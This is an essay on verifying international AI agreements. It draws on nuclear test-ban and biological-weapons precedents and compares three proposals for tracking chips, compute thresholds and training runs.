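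Verifiers also have to calibrate their instruments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington later accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. But American estimates were based on tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs more of the seismic waves than at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion looked larger in Kazakhstan. Overestimating the magnitude by 0.3 makes a test look about two and a half times as powerful. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site in the Joint Verification Experiment, and both ratified the treaty two years later. Verifiers would need the same kind of joint measurements to recognize AI training from power-meter readings.

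The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of 321 planned stations that record continuously, because nobody knows when a test will come. Of these, 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 listen for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 listen in the oceans. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. A station in Japan picked up radioactive xenon 55 days after the February 2013 test. By then, less than a thousandth of the most useful kind, xenon-133, was left, because it has a half-life of 5.2 days.

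The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but they can't begin until it enters into force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Governments still argue about secret tests. In February 2026 a US diplomat accused China of conducting some, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

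Continuous monitoring of training runs would be the counterpart to this network. But seismic waves can be detected from other countries without anyone's permission, while the signs of training are hard to pick up outside the building. A verifier therefore could not find undeclared runs using a network in friendly countries. A state also can't control how many earthquakes occur, whereas an operator can choose to run lawful jobs that look like training. In one respect, a ban on training would accomplish more than a ban on tests, because a state can build a simple nuclear weapon without testing it but can't have a new frontier model unless somebody has trained one.

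### Pathogens that grow back

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except for peaceful purposes. Inspectors who counted a stockpile would learn little about what a state could have a week later. If bacteria double every hour and have enough nutrients, a milligram can in principle become a kilogram in 20 hours, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A state could destroy its stockpile in front of inspectors, keep a small vial in a freezer and regrow it whenever it liked.

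The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons program, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies and defense laboratories without making violations much easier to detect. War on the Rocks lists biodefense among the political disputes that defeated the protocol. Biodefense was a difficult subject because a laboratory studying a pathogen to develop a vaccine does some of the same work as one developing a weapon.

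Inspectors have had more success tracking what a weapons program consumes. Iraq had imported nutrient medium for growing bacteria, and in 1995 UN inspectors could not account for about 17 tons of it. The country's hospitals needed only a small fraction of that amount. Iraq then admitted it had produced biological agents for weapons. However, the inspectors had unusually strong rights, which Iraq had accepted after losing a war.

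Model weights pose much the same problem as a vial of bacteria in a freezer, and the same political disputes would probably recur. AI companies have training methods to protect, and a government that wants to defend its networks may need models that could also attack them. But a state can grow bacteria in equipment that exists almost everywhere, while running a model takes AI chips. A verifier could track these chips, which are much scarcer than nutrient medium, although one copy of a model needs only a few.

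### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Some nuclear weapons specialists question how much AI policy should borrow from their field. Panda and Chris LaRoche wrote a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs on what Panda calls the trouble with the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon still think nuclear experience can help turn technical work on AI verification into agreements and lasting institutions. But they warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both within and between countries, and they expect the same for AI.

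Russia stopped New START's data exchange over Ukraine, and inspectors left Iran because of a war. Better seals or sensors would not have prevented either. However, technical differences affected how much each verifier knew afterward. The United States could still rule out large violations of New START in 2024, partly because satellites can see silos and submarines. The IAEA could say very little about Iran's uranium, which was stored in containers that fit on a truck.

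An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a deeper difference between nuclear and AI agreements is what each side has to gain. Washington and Moscow could accept limits on nuclear weapons partly because each accepted that it was vulnerable to the other. If a lead in AI might give one country a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to agree to monitoring. The essay therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each country declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, with no cap on what the models can do. This would reduce the risk of a surprise, but it would appeal to both sides only if each expected a small lead to be temporary.

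The essay also argues that AI worsens the old fear that inspectors will learn too much, because future analysis might extract secrets from compliance reports that look harmless today. Under New START, hosts could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a comparable safeguard for AI that would let the inspected side check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. It concedes that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a state.

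Verifiers can also look beyond nuclear weapons for precedents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) matches each of its proposed methods to a past use. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to look for exaggeration. American officials check on foreign buyers of US weapons before and after delivery. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

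These examples involve trade and ordinary business, so they are closer to AI chips than missiles are. But the whistleblower payments and the checks on weapons buyers depend on a government that can punish rule-breakers. Rival states have no such authority over each other, and an engineer who reported a secret data center to a foreign verifier might go to prison.

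## Which kind of target an AI agreement should limit

*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares AI chips to fissile material on the grounds that, in each case, tracking one scarce resource deals with most of the risk. It argues that dangerous models need many specialized chips, and that these chips last for years and inspectors can count them, whereas occasional checks can miss training runs and model weights. On this argument, an agreement should track or limit chips before trying to control anything else.

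Tracking chips and limiting them are separate policies. A register shows a verifier where the chips are but lets an operator buy as many as it likes, while a cap also restricts lawful work. A sound objection to a cap may therefore not apply to a register.

### Algorithmic efficiency

How many chips a dangerous model needs depends on how well developers use them. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, and it rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes 29 days today will take

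29 / gᵗ days

after t years on the same chips. With g = 3, that is about 10 days after one year and 3 days after two. Inspectors would still count the same 100,000 chips, but they would need about 260 random visits a year instead of 29 for a 90% chance of catching the run. The operator could also keep to 29 days and use 11,000 chips, which is close to the size at which satellites stop being much help.

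Other estimates from 2025 were higher. One put the annual factor at about 6. Others put it at 16 to 60 for the computation a later developer needs to match what a leading model can already do. The table applies each rate to the same 29-day result. Its last column shows when 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could produce that result within a year.

| Annual fall in computation needed | Time for the 29-day result, two years later | Years until 16 H100s could do it within a year |
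|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 days | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 19 hours | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 2.7 hours | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 12 minutes | 1.5 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, since a rate that high may not last two years. The estimates also measure partly different things. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is reachable, and can probably copy published methods or train on the leading model's answers. An agreement meant to stop a capability from spreading therefore has to plan for the faster rates. The slower rates are a better guide for an agreement meant to prevent a capability that no model has yet, because there is nobody to catch up with.

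Even the slow rate is an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another improvement that large would shorten the 29-day run to four days as soon as an operator adopted it, and other governments might not learn of it until later.

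### Lowering the threshold or restricting research

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let more capable models stay below it and growing budgets push more ordinary models above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the training computation of frontier models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, covered clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast networking. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, but if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, about 11,000 could achieve the same result two years later.

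The parties could keep lowering the limit. Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it. The permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink too. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below one after three years. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

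The draft would therefore restrict research as well. It covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. For medium-sized runs, inspectors would compare the training code with a list of approved techniques. A method missing from the list would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

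Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for a verifier to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This answers the efficiency objection, but it gives up much of what made chips an attractive target, because a verifier can't count ideas the way it can count chips. Monitoring researchers becomes even less useful if AI systems do more of the research. Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to advance it substantially, but that judgment dates from August 2025 and is already old.

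In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assume that developers can train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to reach small data centers too. They still expect hardware to remain a useful point of control, because developers can't train or run AI without it. That is a good reason to track chips, but it doesn't show that a verifier could find all the small data centers.

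A cap on chips stays useful for longer if each government mainly worries that the other will get ahead, because a new algorithm that spreads to both countries leaves their relative positions much the same. If they worry instead about a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, the cap only delays the danger, perhaps by a few years if algorithms improve at the slower rates.

### More capability without a large training run

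An operator can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, for example by giving a reasoning model more computation for each question. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that this can add new capabilities. He regards training computation as a warning sign that is useful for now but will need replacing.

Long reasoning weakens a limit on training runs more than a limit on chips. A rule about training wouldn't cover it, but it requires chips, so an operator with few chips can do only a limited amount of it.

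Further training of existing models is harder to deal with. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. The draft treaty treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and prohibits it above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about 73 days. The agreement would therefore let unmonitored operators keep enough hardware to break this rule, and would rely on other methods to catch them.

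An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not hold up if such an approach succeeded. There is no evidence about when that might happen, so the possibility is a reason to keep the agreement easy to change, but it doesn't justify leaving chips untracked in the meantime.

### How complete the count must be

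Chips last, and a verifier can count the ones it finds, but perhaps a million H100-equivalents have no known owner. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement shouldn't track only new production and ignore these older chips, even if new chips will soon outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A thousand hidden chips can do the same amount of work whether the world has 20 million chips or 100 million.

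How many missing chips a verifier can tolerate depends on the training limit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic in earlier examples. On that assumption:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |

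Overlooking a cluster of 1,000 chips poses little immediate danger if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ it could let an operator finish a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about finding data centers of 10,000 if the operator disguises the building. No one can therefore currently enforce the draft treaty's training limit by finding hardware alone.

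A high limit, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, is easier to check, but it may soon permit the models negotiators wanted to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The amount of training computation these four would prohibit ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the threefold annual rate, that thousandfold difference equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

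The durability of chips also helps a government that breaks the agreement openly, because it will still have the chips after it expels the inspectors. Even at the slower speed used earlier, 100,000 of them could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues considered preventing this by decommissioning all AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the lawful uses of the chips. They chose instead to keep the chips in a limited number of monitored places, partly because other governments could more easily disable them there.

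### What monitoring adds to a chip count

Occasional checks miss training runs and model weights, but power meters, logs and guarded sites can partly make up for that. Daley argues that a large training run is a reasonably visible industrial event, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. On this view, an agreement could regulate training directly without limiting the number of chips.

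However, meters and logs work only where the verifier has already found the chips. MIRI likewise has states first identify the data centers that could carry out large runs, then check what happens inside them. In Daley's own example, a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories.

Continuous monitoring strengthens the case for a register and weakens the case for a cap. If the verifier could reliably see what every chip was doing, the number of chips would hardly matter. A cap makes up for not having that knowledge by slowing a forbidden run enough for a verifier with poor monitoring to catch it. But it also restricts every permitted use of the chips.

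### The cost to lawful users

An operator can switch a fleet of chips from lawful work to forbidden training without changing the hardware, so any rule strict enough to prevent this will affect people who never intended to break it. The draft treaty would let operators keep running existing models and allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But if the technical body could not establish that chips were being used in compliance with the treaty, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

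Leaving chips idle is expensive even counting only the hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion, and if they last four years, each idle month wastes about $65 million. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure would be about $13 billion a month, although newer chips cost less for the same computing power. These estimates leave out the value of the work the chips would have done for their users.

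Less drastic restrictions also have drawbacks. The draft allows the technical body to slow the connections between chips, limit the chips' speed or restrict the number formats they can use. These measures would make forbidden training harder, but they could also hinder climate modeling or permitted training. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially onerous, since many companies already rent computing power in the cloud. But a company that bought its own chips to keep its data on site would probably find it onerous.

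Military and intelligence data centers are harder to verify. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors, and Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find this unfair. A rival would also have good reason to suspect those sites in particular. Harack and colleagues instead assume that future treaties may need detailed rules even for very sensitive uses, and look for ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets.

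Under the power-off rule, the operator bears the consequences when the evidence is unclear. An ordinary inspection system lets an operator keep working until somebody proves a violation, but the draft requires it to make its work easy to verify or lose the use of its chips. This gives honest operators a reason to cooperate, but the rule could also tempt a rival to find every new monitoring method inadequate. To prevent abuse, the draft lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, but as written, either could apparently use the veto to keep its own suspicious chips running.

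### Three designs compared

The draft treaty would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Operators would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve them in writing. The 10²⁴ limit is slightly below the computation used for some near-frontier models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to leave some room for better algorithms.

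In Daley's 2026 example, the bargain described earlier, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He doesn't specify how large a run must be to require declaration. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering, and the secretariat could request access if it found discrepancies.

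Harack and colleagues propose installing specialized verification hardware in data centers and creating a separate data center, verified by both sides, to run calculations that check compliance while protecting the operator's private information. The system is meant to check whatever rules about AI development or use the parties adopt, so the proposal doesn't set a training threshold. They think the system could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but they classify rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today.

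| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Declared runs (Daley) | Monitored data centers (Harack and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Unmonitored clusters, large training runs and some research | Undeclared large runs | Whatever computing the parties agree to restrict |
| Threshold | 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster; training prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored above 10²² | An unspecified amount of training computation | None set |
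| Lawful work | Continues if the verifier can check it; otherwise the chips go off | Continues, including declared frontier training | Continues under the agreed rules |
| Warning of a violation | Possibly before training starts, if inspectors find an undeclared cluster | During a secret run, if monitoring catches it | Depends on how quickly the parties check the work |
| What it can miss | Small hidden clusters, secret research, open withdrawal | Efficient runs below the threshold, divided runs, gains from inference | Hidden data centers and mobile devices such as weapons |

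Today's monitoring is immature, and each design responds to this differently. The draft treaty would require shutting down whatever nobody can verify, while Daley would settle for advance notice. Harack and colleagues propose building better instruments over several years.

Only the draft treaty acts soon enough for a government that thinks the next large model might be catastrophic. Its breadth is also a political weakness, since rivals would have to accept limits on chips, training and research together. Daley's design would require much less of them, but the notice has to come in time. Daley writes that finding a secret run after the operator has copied the model provides "information, not a warning", so he wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. The Oxford design is the most attractive for countries that want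 to keep using AI widely, provided they have time to wait.

The parties could also adopt the designs in sequence. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. A shared chip register would be a sensible first step because it is useful under all three designs and becomes harder to compile as chips spread. Declarations of large runs could follow while engineers test the monitoring hardware. The parties would then need a cap or a power-off rule only where monitoring remained too weak for the danger they wanted to prevent.

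Whichever design they choose, the parties should decide at the start how thresholds will fall. At the threefold rate, a limit would have to drop by about 42% every six months to keep restricting the same capability. The draft treaty requires the United States and China to agree to each lasting change, so either country could keep the old limit in place while algorithms improved. It would be safer to schedule the reductions in the agreement and require both governments' consent to cancel any of them.
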